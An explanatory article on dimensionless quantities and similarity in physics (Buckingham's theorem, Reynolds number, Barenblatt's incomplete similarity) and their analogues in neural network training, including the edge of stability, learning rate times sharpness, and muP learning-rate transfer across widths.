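# Dimensionless quantities in neural network training

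## Similarity in physics and the quantities in a training run

A dimensionless quantity is a number that stays the same when the units of measurement change. One example is the roughness of a pipe's wall divided by the pipe's diameter, which is the same in inches and in millimetres. Engineers rely on such numbers when they test a small model of a ship, wing or pipe in place of the full-size object. If the relevant dimensionless numbers are equal for both, the two are similar, meaning they behave the same way once each quantity is divided by its own natural scale.

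Developers of large neural networks also usually train several small ones first, tune the settings on them, and extrapolate. Knowing which numbers to hold fixed as the network grows would help a great deal. The candidates combine quantities such as the size of the network, the amount of text it trains on, and the size of its updates. Physicists have worked on the same kind of problem for more than a century, and both their difficulties and their successes are instructive here.

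### Two pipes and one number

Suppose an engineer wants to know how much pressure water will lose to friction in a smooth pipe. Four things bear on the answer: the pipe's diameter d, the water's average speed U, its density ρ and its viscosity μ (how strongly it resists being sheared). The Reynolds number combines all four:

Re = ρUd/μ

Sanfins, Ramos and Naiff (2024) use pipe flow to show why this is useful in *Similarity Learning with neural networks*. Their friction factor f is the pressure drop per metre times d, divided by 2ρU². In a smooth pipe, f depends only on the Reynolds number.

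Water has a density of 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre and a viscosity of about 0.001 pascal-seconds. If it moves at 0.5 metres per second through a pipe 10 centimetres wide, its Reynolds number is 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.001, or 50,000. Halving the diameter to 5 centimetres and doubling the speed to 1 metre per second leaves the Reynolds number at 50,000, so the friction factor is the same in both pipes. The pressure drop per metre is 2ρU²f/d, which is eight times as large in the small pipe. If a gauge on the small pipe shows a loss of 200 pascals per metre, an engineer can calculate that the large pipe will lose 25 without building it or solving the equations of turbulent flow.

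The general rule is named after Edgar Buckingham, who published it in 1914. If a physical relation holds among n variables whose units involve k independent base units, one can rewrite it as a relation among n − k dimensionless groups, each a product of powers of the original variables. This is possible because a physical law cannot depend on the choice of units. The smooth pipe has five variables (pressure drop per metre, density, speed, viscosity, diameter) and three base units (mass, length, time), which leaves two groups, the friction factor and the Reynolds number.

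The engineering textbook chapter *Dimensional Analysis* finds the Reynolds number for a sphere in a wind tunnel by balancing exponents. The same steps work for a pipe. The chapter multiplies the viscosity μ by unknown powers of the density ρ, speed U and diameter d, and requires mass, length and time to cancel in the product ρ^a U^b d^c μ. Viscosity has units of mass/(length × time), density has units of mass/length³, and speed has units of length/time. Mass therefore cancels if a + 1 = 0, time if −b − 1 = 0, and length if −3a + b + c − 1 = 0. The only solution is a = b = c = −1, which gives μ/(ρUd), the reciprocal of the Reynolds number.

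Because k counts only independent units, it can be smaller than the number of base units. *Dimensionless machine learning* (Villar, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of three velocities. Metres and seconds are two base units, but here they occur only in the combination metres per second, so k is one and the three velocities leave two ratios.

### What the theorem leaves open

Buckingham's theorem shortens the list of variables but does not give the function that connects the remaining groups. In slow, orderly (laminar) flow, the friction factor falls as 1/Re. In turbulent flow, for Reynolds numbers between about 4,000 and 100,000, it falls roughly as 1/Re^(1/4). Neither law follows from units alone. Experiments are also needed to find sudden changes. The drag coefficient of a smooth sphere drops steeply between Reynolds numbers of about 300,000 and 400,000, so an engineer who measured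 it only up to 200,000 and extended the curve past the drop would greatly overestimate the drag.

An engineer can also leave a relevant variable off the list, such as the roughness of a sphere. The dimples on a golf ball, for example, reduce its drag at the speeds golfers hit it. Adding the height of the roughness to the list produces one more group, roughness height divided by diameter. Two balls with equal Reynolds numbers can have different drag if this ratio differs between them.

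Even with a complete list of quantities, the theorem doesn't give a unique set of groups or rank them by importance. In *AI Buckingham*, Cheng, Zhang and He (2026) describe both as fundamental limitations of the theorem and use data to get around them. One of their cases is a conducting fluid flowing through a square duct in a magnetic field. Six input quantities and four base units give two groups, but a single group was enough to predict the average speed across 483 simulations. The magnetic field contributed almost nothing to that group (its fitted exponent was 0.005). This result holds over the simulated range, but the other group might well matter in a much stronger field.

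Two systems are strictly similar only if every governing group matches, which test facilities often cannot achieve. A wind tunnel may reproduce an aircraft's Reynolds number but not its Mach number, the speed divided by the speed of sound, which matters once the air compresses appreciably. Yuan and Lozano-Durán (2025), in *Dimensionless learning based on information*, propose a measure of this partial similarity. They estimate the mutual information I between the groups that match and the outcome of interest, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The degree of similarity is 1 − e^(−I), which is zero if the matched groups carry no information about the outcome and close to one if they nearly determine it. Because the measure depends on the outcome chosen, the same wind-tunnel model can represent the aircraft better for some purposes than for others.

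### Complete and incomplete similarity

Often one of the groups is extremely large or extremely small. The mathematician Grigory Barenblatt spent much of his career studying when such a group can be dropped. With two groups, this means examining the outcome Π = Φ(Π₁, Π₂) as Π₂ grows without limit or shrinks to zero.

If Φ settles down to a finite value other than zero, Π₂ simply drops out and the outcome depends on Π₁ alone. Barenblatt called this complete similarity. If Φ does not settle, there may still be a way to get rid of one variable, because the relation may take the form

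Π = Π₂^β × Φ₁(Π₁ × Π₂^γ)

with fixed exponents β and γ. This is incomplete similarity. Data that seemed to need two variables again fall on one curve, but only after someone finds the exponents, and no analysis of units will produce them. There is also no guarantee that they exist. *Origin of the power-law profile in a core-collapsing galactic globular-cluster model* (2025), which applies Barenblatt's scheme to star clusters, lists the remaining possibility, in which the function shows no similarity of any kind.

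Rough pipes provide the standard example. In 1932 and 1933 Johann Nikuradse measured friction in pipes that he had roughened with sand grains of a known size r. The friction factor now depends on two groups, Re and r/d. In the smoothest pipes it falls as 1/Re^(1/4). In rough pipes at very high Reynolds numbers it stops depending on Re at all and varies as (r/d)^(1/3), which is complete similarity in the Reynolds number. For the region in between, Goldenfeld, in *Roughness-induced critical phenomena in a turbulent flow*, proposed the form

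f = Re^(−1/4) × g(Re^α × r/d)

and fixed α with a short argument. At high Re the function g has to grow as the one-third power of its argument, to agree with the rough-pipe law. The total power of Re is then α/3 − 1/4, and it has to vanish, because friction there no longer depends on Re. So α is 3/4. When Goldenfeld plotted f × Re^(1/4) against Re^(3/4) × r/d, Nikuradse's measurements, which had spread over a plane, fell close to a single curve.

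Dimensional analysis could not have given the exponent 3/4, because Re and r/d are already dimensionless and any power of one times any power of the other is an equally valid group. The exponents 1/4 and 1/3 came from experiments, and the 3/4 follows from them. With these exponents, engineers can run scale tests that Buckingham's theorem alone would not allow. Within the range of the law, an engineer can make the flow 16 times as fast and the sand grains one eighth as large, and expect exactly half the friction factor, although the two flows have very different Reynolds numbers.

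Goldenfeld noted small deviations from the collapse and could not tell whether they came from the data or from something deeper. *Turbulence as a problem in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2016) likewise calls the collapse very encouraging but not perfect. Goldenfeld also expected the curve to change with the type of roughness, so the curve for Nikuradse's sand may not apply to a corroded pipe.

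It can be hard to tell in advance which kind of similarity a problem has. *Complete and incomplete similarity. Self-similar solutions of the first and second kind* (Barenblatt, 2003) describes an idealized flood, released all at once at a single point, which dimensional analysis solves in closed form. If some of the fluid soaks away, a seemingly slight change, the idealized problem no longer has a solution and the dimensional argument ends in a contradiction. *Self-Similar Solutions of the Second Kind in Nonlinear Filtration* (Barenblatt and Sivashinskii, 1969) explains that in such problems, the exponent that dimensional analysis cannot supply comes from solving the equations.

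Measurements do not always settle whether similarity is complete, either. The textbook law for the speed of turbulent flow near a wall is logarithmic and assumes complete similarity in the Reynolds number. Barenblatt and Goldenfeld, in *Does Fully-Developed Turbulence Exist?*, instead defend a power law whose exponent is roughly 3/(2 ln Re). The exponent falls from about 0.14 at a Reynolds number of 50,000 to about 0.10 at five million. This change is so slow that the boundary of the family of power-law curves lies close to the textbook line, even though the two laws disagree in the limit of infinite Reynolds number. Anyone who fits an exponent to data from a few sizes, including network sizes, likewise risks mistaking a slowly changing exponent for a constant one.

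### What goes into a training run

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) describes a deep learning system by its architecture, data, task and learning rule, and the basic vocabulary fits under those headings.

The architecture is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. N is the number of parameters. Most of them are weights, which multiply the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. The width is the number of units in a layer, and the depth is the number of layers.

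For a language model the data are text, cut into tokens, which are words or parts of words. D stands for the total number of tokens that the model processes in training. The task is to predict each token from the ones before it, and the loss measures how badly the model does: it is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a loss of ln 10, about 2.3. (The unit, for natural logarithms, is the nat.)

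The learning rule turns errors into changes of the parameters. The gradient of the loss lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased a little. Gradient descent moves every parameter the opposite way:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate scales each update. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a batch of examples, because using all the data for every update would take too much computation. A run over D tokens in batches of B tokens takes T = D/B steps, or updates. For example, a run over 600 million tokens in batches of half a million takes 1,200 steps.

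Most language models are trained with Adam, a relative of SGD. Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second, so the step size hardly depends on the overall scale of the gradients. Many recipes add weight decay, which shrinks every parameter by a small fraction at each step. In AdamW, the common version, that fraction is the learning rate times a weight-decay coefficient.

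The hyperparameters of a training run are the settings a person chooses before it starts, such as the learning rate, batch size, width and depth. In one respect, a training run is much better suited to a scale test than a pipe is. Its equations are known exactly because they are written as code, and, as Simon and colleagues point out, an experimenter can record every weight, gradient and loss value.

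### Counts have no units

Buckingham's theorem does not shorten this list. Parameters, tokens, layers, units in a layer, examples in a batch and steps are all counts, which are already dimensionless, so k is zero and n − k is still six. Some of the counts are related, since T is D/B by definition and N follows from the architecture, but these relations are arithmetic and do not come from units.

So the fact that tokens per parameter, D/N, is dimensionless is no evidence in its favour, because D/N², D/√N and D itself are dimensionless too. (The token is also a somewhat arbitrary unit, since splitting the same text differently changes D.) Units also could not determine how Goldenfeld should combine Re and r/d. If some combination of counts makes small and large networks similar, its exponents will have to come from an analysis of how training proceeds or from experiments at several sizes.

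The values of a network's parameters depend partly on something like a choice of units of measurement. A common type of neuron passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Doubling all the weights that lead into such a neuron and halving all the weights that lead out of it changes many of the network's parameters but leaves the function it computes exactly the same. Switching from metres to feet similarly changes the number for a pipe's length without changing the pipe.

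Villar and colleagues had already described a change of physical units as a group of rescalings that acts on a model's input data. In *Neural Dimensional Analysis*, Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to quantities inside the network, which have no physical units. In their definition, one first declares which positive rescalings count as changes of unit. A quantity's unit is then its transformation law, the rule for how it changes under those rescalings, and a quantity is dimensionless if it does not change.

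As in physics, two quantities in a network can be added only if they rescale in the same way, and the input to an exponential must be dimensionless. The gradient with respect to an internal quantity has the inverse of that quantity's units, because multiplying the quantity by c while keeping the loss the same divides the gradient by c. The typical size of a quantity times the typical size of its gradient is therefore dimensionless, so this product can be used to compare parts of a network that have different units. The learning rate of plain gradient descent has units, since rescaling the parameters by c requires a learning rate c² times as large.

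This makes Buckingham's theorem applicable. Rescalings can remove learning rates, initial weight sizes and similar quantities from the list of variables, or require them to appear only in combination with one another, but they do not change width, depth, N or D.

The experiments in *Neural Dimensional Analysis* test an architecture rather than similarity between sizes. Kim and colleagues used their rules to design a variant of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and compared it with other variants at between 51 million and 1 billion parameters. In one experiment that bears directly on units, they multiplied an internal state of the trained network by factors from 0.01 to 100, and the loss did not change to the precision they report.

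They also reused the hyperparameters from an 8-layer network, unchanged, at 48 layers and got a loss of 3.903 nats, against 4.243 for the next-best architecture. This is good evidence that the design tolerates deeper networks without retuning. But the comparison is between architectures at the same depth, so the experiments don't show whether a small and a large network of the same design behave alike after suitable rescaling.

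Simon and colleagues compare training to fluid flow. They write that the Reynolds number determines whether the flow in a pipe is laminar or turbulent. Solving for the path of a turbulent fluid is extremely difficult, but it is very useful to predict quickly whether there will be turbulence and what will happen if the pipe gets wider or the flow faster. In their view, one likewise cannot solve for the full course of training, but can often predict roughly what changing one hyperparameter will do. The comparison is apt, but it concerns hyperparameters in general and does not identify any one number as the Reynolds number of training.

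### Three tests for a candidate

Anyone who proposes such a number can put three questions to it.

A dimensionless quantity should keep its value under a change of units. This is a demanding test for a number that contains a learning rate, because the weights can be rescaled without changing what the network computes, and the number should stay the same when they are. A ratio of counts, such as tokens per parameter or depth over width, passes automatically, so it has to be judged almost entirely by experiment.

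One test of a dimensionless quantity is to hold it fixed, change the size of the network, and check whether the behaviour stays the same after rescaling. The friction factor passes this test in the two pipes. For networks, the evidence has to come from runs at several sizes, preferably far apart, since a slowly drifting exponent can look constant over a short range. It also matters what else the experimenter held fixed, because a second quantity may be partly responsible for the result.

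Equal Reynolds numbers guarantee equal friction factors in smooth pipes, but not in rough pipes or in gas moving close to the speed of sound. For a network, a dimensionless number might predict the best learning rate, the final loss, the course of the loss during training, or what the finished model can do and how it acts. It might predict the loss very well and the rest poorly. This matters for safety because people often use smaller systems to study dangerous or expensive ones.

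## Learning rate times curvature

The product of the learning rate and the curvature of the loss is the closest thing in a training run to a dimensionless group in physics. Both factors have units, and the units cancel. The product also has a critical value of 2, which can be derived in a few lines of algebra. Many networks reach this value during training without deliberate tuning.

### Why the units cancel

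Curvature is the second derivative of the loss, or how fast the slope changes with a parameter. Under the unit rules of Kim and colleagues, multiplying every parameter by c divides the gradient by c and requires a learning rate c² times as large. It also divides the curvature by c², since the gradient is smaller by a factor of c and changes over distances c times as long. The factors of c² cancel, so the learning rate times the curvature stays the same.

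The units of the loss cancel too. Switching from nats to bits multiplies every loss and every curvature by 1.44, and dividing the learning rate by 1.44 makes up for it.

The cancellation fails if different parameters change by different factors. For example, suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, with a loss of (ab − 1)²/2. The loss is zero whenever ab = 1, and the sharpness (the largest curvature in any direction) is then a² + b². This is 2 if both weights are 1, but 4.25 if a is 2 and b is 1/2. The two networks compute the same function, but at a learning rate of 0.5, the product of learning rate and sharpness is 1 for the first and about 2.1 for the second. Only separate learning rates for the two weights would keep that product the same.

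### Why the threshold is 2

For a single parameter θ and a loss of hθ²/2, the curvature is h and the gradient is hθ. With learning rate η, one step of gradient descent gives

new θ = θ − ηhθ = (1 − ηh) × θ

If ηh is below 1, θ approaches the minimum at zero from one side. Between 1 and 2 it overshoots but lands closer each time. At exactly 2 it jumps back and forth between two mirror-image points forever, and above 2 each jump is longer than the last. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, use a curvature of 20 and learning rates of 0.09 and 0.11 as an example. Starting from θ = 1, and with 0.10 added, the values are:

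| Learning rate | Product | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 1.8 | −0.8 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.00001 |
| 0.10 | 2.0 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.11 | 2.2 | −1.2 | 1.44 | 6.2 | 9,100 |

A quadratic loss with many parameters splits into independent directions, each with its own curvature. The sharpest direction crosses the threshold first, and one unstable direction is enough to make training diverge.

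### Sharpness rises to the threshold

A quadratic approximates a neural network's loss near any point, so the conventional advice was to keep the learning rate below 2 divided by the sharpness. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues found that training doesn't stay within this limit for long. They used full-batch gradient descent, which has no sampling noise because it computes every update from the whole training set. They trained eleven fully connected and convolutional networks on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. They also trained three standard image networks on all of CIFAR-10, and a transformer on text.

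In these networks the sharpness rose until it reached 2/η, then hovered at or slightly above that value. In one run with a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness climbed to 200. The parameters then began to swing more and more widely along the sharpest direction, as the quadratic predicts, and about 215 steps later the loss jumped. But the run did not diverge, and the loss kept falling over the long term, with many short rises. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability. Simon and colleagues list it among the simple empirical laws of deep learning, which they compare to Kepler's and Hooke's laws in physics.

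In another run, the experimenters cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 steps. The sharpness immediately started to rise again and stopped only at the new threshold, so the higher learning rate had been limiting it.

This rise is called progressive sharpening. When Cohen and colleagues trained an image network called VGG with steps small enough to avoid the threshold, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Keeping the product of learning rate and sharpness below 2 throughout training would require a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps, whereas training with a learning rate of 0.16 took 329 steps.

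Nobody has fully explained progressive sharpening. It is weaker in wider networks, in shallower ones and on easier tasks. With the cross-entropy loss, which language models use, the sharpness often drops near the end of training. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) adds that sharpening occurs only if the sharpness starts below the level at which it would settle and the learning rate is low enough to let it rise.

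### What keeps training from diverging

The two-weight network shows how training can cross the threshold and recover. Let r be the error, ab − 1. One step changes a to a − ηrb and b to b − ηra, so that

new (a² − b²) = (1 − η²r²) × old (a² − b²)

Because the error r is squared, it shrinks the imbalance between the weights, a² − b², whether it is positive or negative, and more balanced solutions have lower sharpness. With a learning rate of 0.5, the sharpness threshold is 4. Starting from a = 2 and b = 0.6, the error swings between roughly +0.2 and −0.25, and the imbalance falls from 3.64 to 3.36 in six steps. A solution with that imbalance has a sharpness of about 3.9, just under the threshold, and the swings begin to shrink.

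Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, derive this kind of feedback for a large class of losses. They follow two quantities: x, the displacement along the sharpest direction, and y, the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. The two go through a cycle:

1. While x is small, progressive sharpening raises y by a steady amount ηα per step.
2. Once y is above zero, each step multiplies x by −(1 + ηy), so the swings grow exponentially.
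3. With x large, the gradient gains a noticeable extra term, x²/2 times the gradient of the sharpness. A step against this term lowers the sharpness. The change in y per step is now η(α − βx²/2), where β is the squared length of the sharpness gradient, so y falls once x exceeds √(2α/β).
4. When y drops below zero, the swings shrink and sharpening takes over again.

The extra term comes from the cubic part of the loss, which a quadratic approximation leaves out. As a result, gradient descent behaves roughly as if it were minimizing the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. The analysis assumes that progressive sharpening occurs and that there is only one unstable direction.

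Often several directions reach the threshold together, and their swings interact in complex and often chaotic ways. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, which appeared at a conference in 2025, avoid the problem by averaging the swings out. The averaged parameters w follow a smooth path, the central flow. With L for the loss, S for the sharpness and ∇ for a gradient, its equation for one unstable direction is

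dw/dt = −η × (∇L + ½σ²∇S)

This is ordinary descent plus a constant push towards lower sharpness. The strength of the push depends on σ², the variance of the swings. The sharpness stays at exactly 2/η only when σ² is 2α/β, the square of the turning point in step 3. A more general version covers any number of unstable directions.

The derivation is informal, but in practical networks the flow stayed close to the real training path and accurately predicted the size of the swings. Training can make progress while the loss fluctuates because the loss along the flow falls steadily and the swings add a varying amount to it. The theory covers only full-batch training, and it does not explain progressive sharpening either.

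### Momentum, Adam and small batches

Momentum replaces the latest gradient with a running average of recent ones, which changes the threshold. For Adam's type of average, the critical product of learning rate and curvature is (2 + 2β₁)/(1 − β₁), where β₁ is the weight on the old average at each step. At the common setting of β₁ = 0.9, it is 38. Since β₁ has no units, it acts as a second dimensionless group, like relative roughness in a pipe.

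Adam also divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so the relevant curvature is the one after the same rescaling. If all parameters grow by a factor of c, Adam's learning rate must grow by c instead of c², and the rescaled curvature shrinks by c, so their product stays the same. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues measured the rescaled sharpness in full-batch training of several image networks in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022), and found that it settled near 38/η.

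However, the raw sharpness kept rising. At small learning rates, the swings produce large gradients, which increase the number Adam divides by. The rescaled sharpness then drops back below the threshold even though the loss surface is no flatter. So the threshold does not keep Adam out of sharp regions as it does plain gradient descent.

With small batches, the sharpness of the full loss levels off below 2/η, at a lower level for smaller batches. In *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) propose using batch sharpness instead, which is the average curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient. In image networks trained with SGD, batch sharpness settled near 2/η across batch sizes.

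However, a quantity near 2/η does not by itself show that curvature is the limit, because Andreyev and Beneventano prove that another ratio takes this value whenever noise keeps the parameters fluctuating, even where the loss is flat. They therefore also changed the learning rate or batch size during training, and the loss spiked only if batch sharpness had already reached 2/η. The measurements in *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) are less clear. In a run with 2/η at 200 and batches of 100, batch sharpness reached about 183 and full-batch sharpness about 200, which gives little reason to prefer batch sharpness.

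### Measurements on language models

Measuring sharpness directly takes a great deal of compute in a large model. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, use a substitute that takes less. They scale an update up or down until it is just big enough to raise the loss, then divide 2 by the learning rate at which this happens. This usually takes only five or six evaluations of the loss.

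In GPT-style models trained with AdamW, the rescaled sharpness fell as the learning rate warmed up, stayed at the threshold while the rate was constant, and rose as the rate decayed. (Weight decay also lowers the threshold, but only by one part in 20,000 with a learning rate of 0.001 and a coefficient of 0.1.) In OLMo-2 7B, an open model, a substitute measure of sharpness dropped early on and then rose through the rest of a run of 4 trillion tokens. This is good evidence of progressive sharpening at a realistic scale, but it doesn't establish that the model was at the threshold, which was also rising as the learning rate fell.

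In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly at over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 training runs, using models of 43 million to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint they replaced the loss with its local quadratic approximation and simulated training on it at various multiples of the actual learning rate. In one example the simulation was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual rate and diverged at 1.2. Many checkpoints were this close to the threshold, and the pattern appeared at all model sizes.

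Not all runs stayed at the threshold. Runs left it after a large enough cut in the learning rate, and runs with small batches stayed below it after the early phase. At a peak learning rate of 0.04, far above the best range, the actual rate was about ten times the critical rate. These runs ended with a higher loss, but they show that training can continue well beyond the supposed limit.

Throughout training, Cai and colleagues also found directions in which the loss curves downwards. On a quadratic, training diverges along such a direction at any learning rate, so they had to cancel this effect before they could look for a threshold. The downward curvature was mostly less than a tenth of the largest upward curvature, but a limit of 2 on the product of learning rate and curvature does not account for it.

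Changing the optimizer can split the threshold into several. In the one-parameter quadratic, three things happen when the product is 2: the loss is the same after a step as before it, each step reverses the last, and the swings neither grow nor shrink. In *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for these effects in language models of up to 1 billion parameters. They used a version of Muon, an optimizer that adjusts each layer's gradient so that it acts with equal strength in all its directions. The average change in loss came close to zero while successive updates were still far from reversing each other. A redefined sharpness leveled off near 2/η, but it no longer determined how closely successive updates aligned.

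### A state more than a setting

The product predicts instability better than it predicts how well the finished network will perform. In a one-dimensional test, *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) accurately predicted spikes in the loss from Adam's version of the threshold. Cohen and colleagues (2021) did not claim that sharpness is connected to performance on new data.

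A related measure does provide some information about abilities. Kalra and colleagues trained OLMo-2 7B further on mixtures of mathematics and its original type of text, and measured how large an update could be before it raised the loss on other material. The measurements suggested a mixture with about 70% original text. In actual training, the best compromise was about 60%, which improved the model's mathematics while preserving its score on a test of general knowledge. The prediction is useful, but it covers only one model and so does not compare model sizes.

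The main difficulty in comparing networks of different sizes is that an experimenter cannot simply hold the product fixed, because the curvature adjusts after they choose the learning rate. Two networks may both be at the threshold, and so have the same product, but differ in their loss, their speed of learning and almost everything else.

The experimenter can set the product at the start of training, but its initial value may reveal little about what follows. For the VGG network with a learning rate of 0.16, the product started at about 1 but would have reached 356 if the sharpness had risen as it did with tiny steps. This hypothetical peak works more like a Reynolds number, since it determines whether a run will enter the unstable regime. But finding it takes a full training run with tiny steps, and it is only reliable for networks that follow the tiny-step path until they reach the threshold,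 which the transformer in the 2021 experiments did not do.

For networks that do follow this path, Cohen and colleagues plotted sharpness against the number of steps times the learning rate and found that the curves for different learning rates coincided until each reached its own threshold. The curves need not coincide across network sizes, because wider networks sharpen less. Two networks of different widths that start with the same product of learning rate and curvature can soon diverge, unless the learning rate and initial weights scale with width in a way that keeps the curvature about the same.

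## Learning rate scaled by width

An experimenter can choose the learning rate so that one step changes the hidden units of wide and narrow networks by about the same amount, but cannot fix the product of learning rate and curvature in advance. Under Adam, matching the changes in hidden units means keeping the learning rate times the width constant. This rule is part of the maximal update parametrization, or muP, which scales initial weights and learning rates with width so that every layer keeps learning at the same pace as width changes.

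### Why the learning rate falls with width

A unit in a hidden layer multiplies n inputs by n weights and adds up the results, where n is the width:

z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

Suppose the inputs h have a typical size of 1. The initial weights are random, so the n terms partly cancel, and their sum is typically √n times the size of a weight. Initial weights of about 1/√n therefore give a z of about 1 at any width.

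The changes from a training step do not cancel in this way. The gradient for each weight is the gradient for z times that weight's input. Adam largely removes the size of the gradient, so its first step moves every weight by about the learning rate η, and only the direction depends on the gradient. If a lower z would reduce the loss, the weights on positive inputs go down and those on negative inputs go up. All n changes then push z the same way:

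change in z ≈ η × n × typical size of an input

Doubling the width doubles the change in each hidden unit on the first step, unless the learning rate is halved. Suppose a learning rate of 0.004 works well at width 256. The learning rate times the width is 1.024, so a network of width 4,096 needs a learning rate of 1.024/4,096, or 0.00025. At 0.004, its first step would change each hidden unit 16 times as much as in the narrow network.

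The exponent depends on how well the weight changes line up with the inputs. If the changes were as unrelated to the inputs as the initial weights are, they would add up to only about η√n, and the wide network could use 0.001. muP assumes full alignment. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) cites measurements in which alignment rises during training but typically stays far below full alignment. As with Goldenfeld's rough pipes, an analysis of units cannot determine the exponent.

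η × n is not strictly dimensionless either. Adam's learning rate has the same units as the weights, so the dimensionless version is η × n × (size of the inputs)/(size of z), which is the relative change in z. η × n is enough only because muP keeps both sizes near 1. The product also changes if a programmer builds a constant into the layer. For example, multiplying a hidden layer's output by 1/n, with larger initial weights to compensate, lets the learning rate stay the same at every width. Kalra and Barkeshli list four versions of muP that differ in this way and train identically, although operations such as gradient clipping can make them train differently.

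### Other layers and plain gradient descent

Other layers follow different rules. In the version of muP without built-in constants, the settings scale with width as follows:

| Layer | Variance of initial weights | Learning rate, Adam | Learning rate, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | constant | constant | n |
| Hidden | 1/n | 1/n | constant |
| Output | 1/n² | 1/n | 1/n |

The input layer of a language model, called the embedding, looks up a list of n numbers for each token. Each number is a single weight rather than a sum over the width, so the embedding can keep its learning rate of 0.004 at width 4,096. The output layer sums n inputs, so its learning rate falls with width as a hidden layer's does, but muP also gives it smaller initial weights.

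Under SGD, step size depends on gradient size, which changes with width. The gradient reaches the hidden layers through the output weights, whose initial size is about 1/n. A constant learning rate therefore moves the hidden weights by about 1/n, as required. The input weights receive equally small gradients but need to move by a constant amount, so their learning rate has to grow in proportion to n. No single product of learning rate and width applies to all of these cases.

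According to *Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm* (Filatov, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Yang, Simon and Bernstein derived the muP rules from a single condition on the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. For a layer with d_in inputs and d_out outputs, the spectral norms of the weight matrix and of each update should both scale as √(d_out/d_in). If the inputs have a typical size of 1, then neither the weights nor the update can make the typical size of the outputs grow without limit as the network widens.

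Adam's learning rates follow from this spectral condition. A fully aligned update has entries of +η and −η, arranged so that its spectral norm is η√(d_in × d_out). Dividing by √(d_out/d_in) leaves η × d_in, the learning rate times the number of inputs to the layer. The number of inputs is n for hidden and output layers but does not depend on width for an input layer. Scion, the optimizer that Filatov and colleagues mainly use, sets the size of every update in a norm chosen for the layer, so the width rule is part of the optimizer.

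The condition controls only how much each layer changes, and the best learning rate could depend on other things too. Filatov and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that the condition guarantees that the best settings carry over from narrow to wide networks. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, call the link a heuristic without guarantees.

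### Evidence for transfer

Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced muP in 2021 to study how infinitely wide networks learn features. In 2022, Yang and colleagues turned it into a practical method in *Tensor Programs V*. They proposed learning-rate transfer, which means tuning the learning rate on a narrow network and then rescaling it for a much wider one without further tuning. Kosson and colleagues list several open language models trained with variants of muP, and report that Meta used its own method, MetaP, for Llama 4. This adoption suggests that muP is useful but does not show which of its rules make it so.

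Kalra and Barkeshli tested the rules separately. They trained GPT-style models of up to about 1 billion parameters with AdamW for 10,000 steps per run, at widths from 128 to 2,048. At every width, they tried a range of learning rates and weight-decay coefficients. Their baseline also scaled the learning rate as 1/n, but in all layers. muP differs from it in the learning rates of the embedding and of the normalization layers (which keep internal values at a standard size), the initial size of the output weights, and a scaling factor in attention.

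After trying all 16 combinations, they traced most of muP's advantage to the embedding. With the 1/n rule, the best learning rate settled towards a fixed value in both the baseline and muP, but the baseline's results were noisy because training was unstable. Raising only the embedding's learning rate to the muP level removed the instability and made the baseline about as good as muP. Lowering the embedding's learning rate early in a muP run left the final loss 0.1 to 0.2 higher. In small image networks, raising the first layer's learning rate in the same way removed most of the drift.

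This supports the 1/n rule for hidden layers and shows why applying it everywhere is a mistake. However, Kalra and Barkeshli used one text dataset, one depth and one random seed per setting. Transfer also depended on warmup, a gradual increase in the learning rate at the start of training, which the theory leaves out. Transfer was unreliable when warmup took 1 to 5% of the run and more consistent at 10%.

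In *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, Apte (2026) tested muP on mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only part of the network. At widths of 128, 256 and 512, a base learning rate of 0.02 gave the lowest loss or came close to it in runs of 5,000 steps. Learning rates from about 0.01 to 0.03 all gave low loss, so a fourfold range of widths is not a very demanding test.

### Stable curvature as an explanation

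muP is not the only way to keep the output of a network stable as it widens. In the neural tangent kernel (NTK) parametrization, each hidden unit changes less and less at larger widths. The output still changes because it adds up many tiny changes, but in the limit of infinite width the features stay frozen. Training then amounts to fitting a linear model to the features that the network had at the start. muP instead makes the updates as large as possible without letting them grow with width, so the hidden features keep changing even in the limit.

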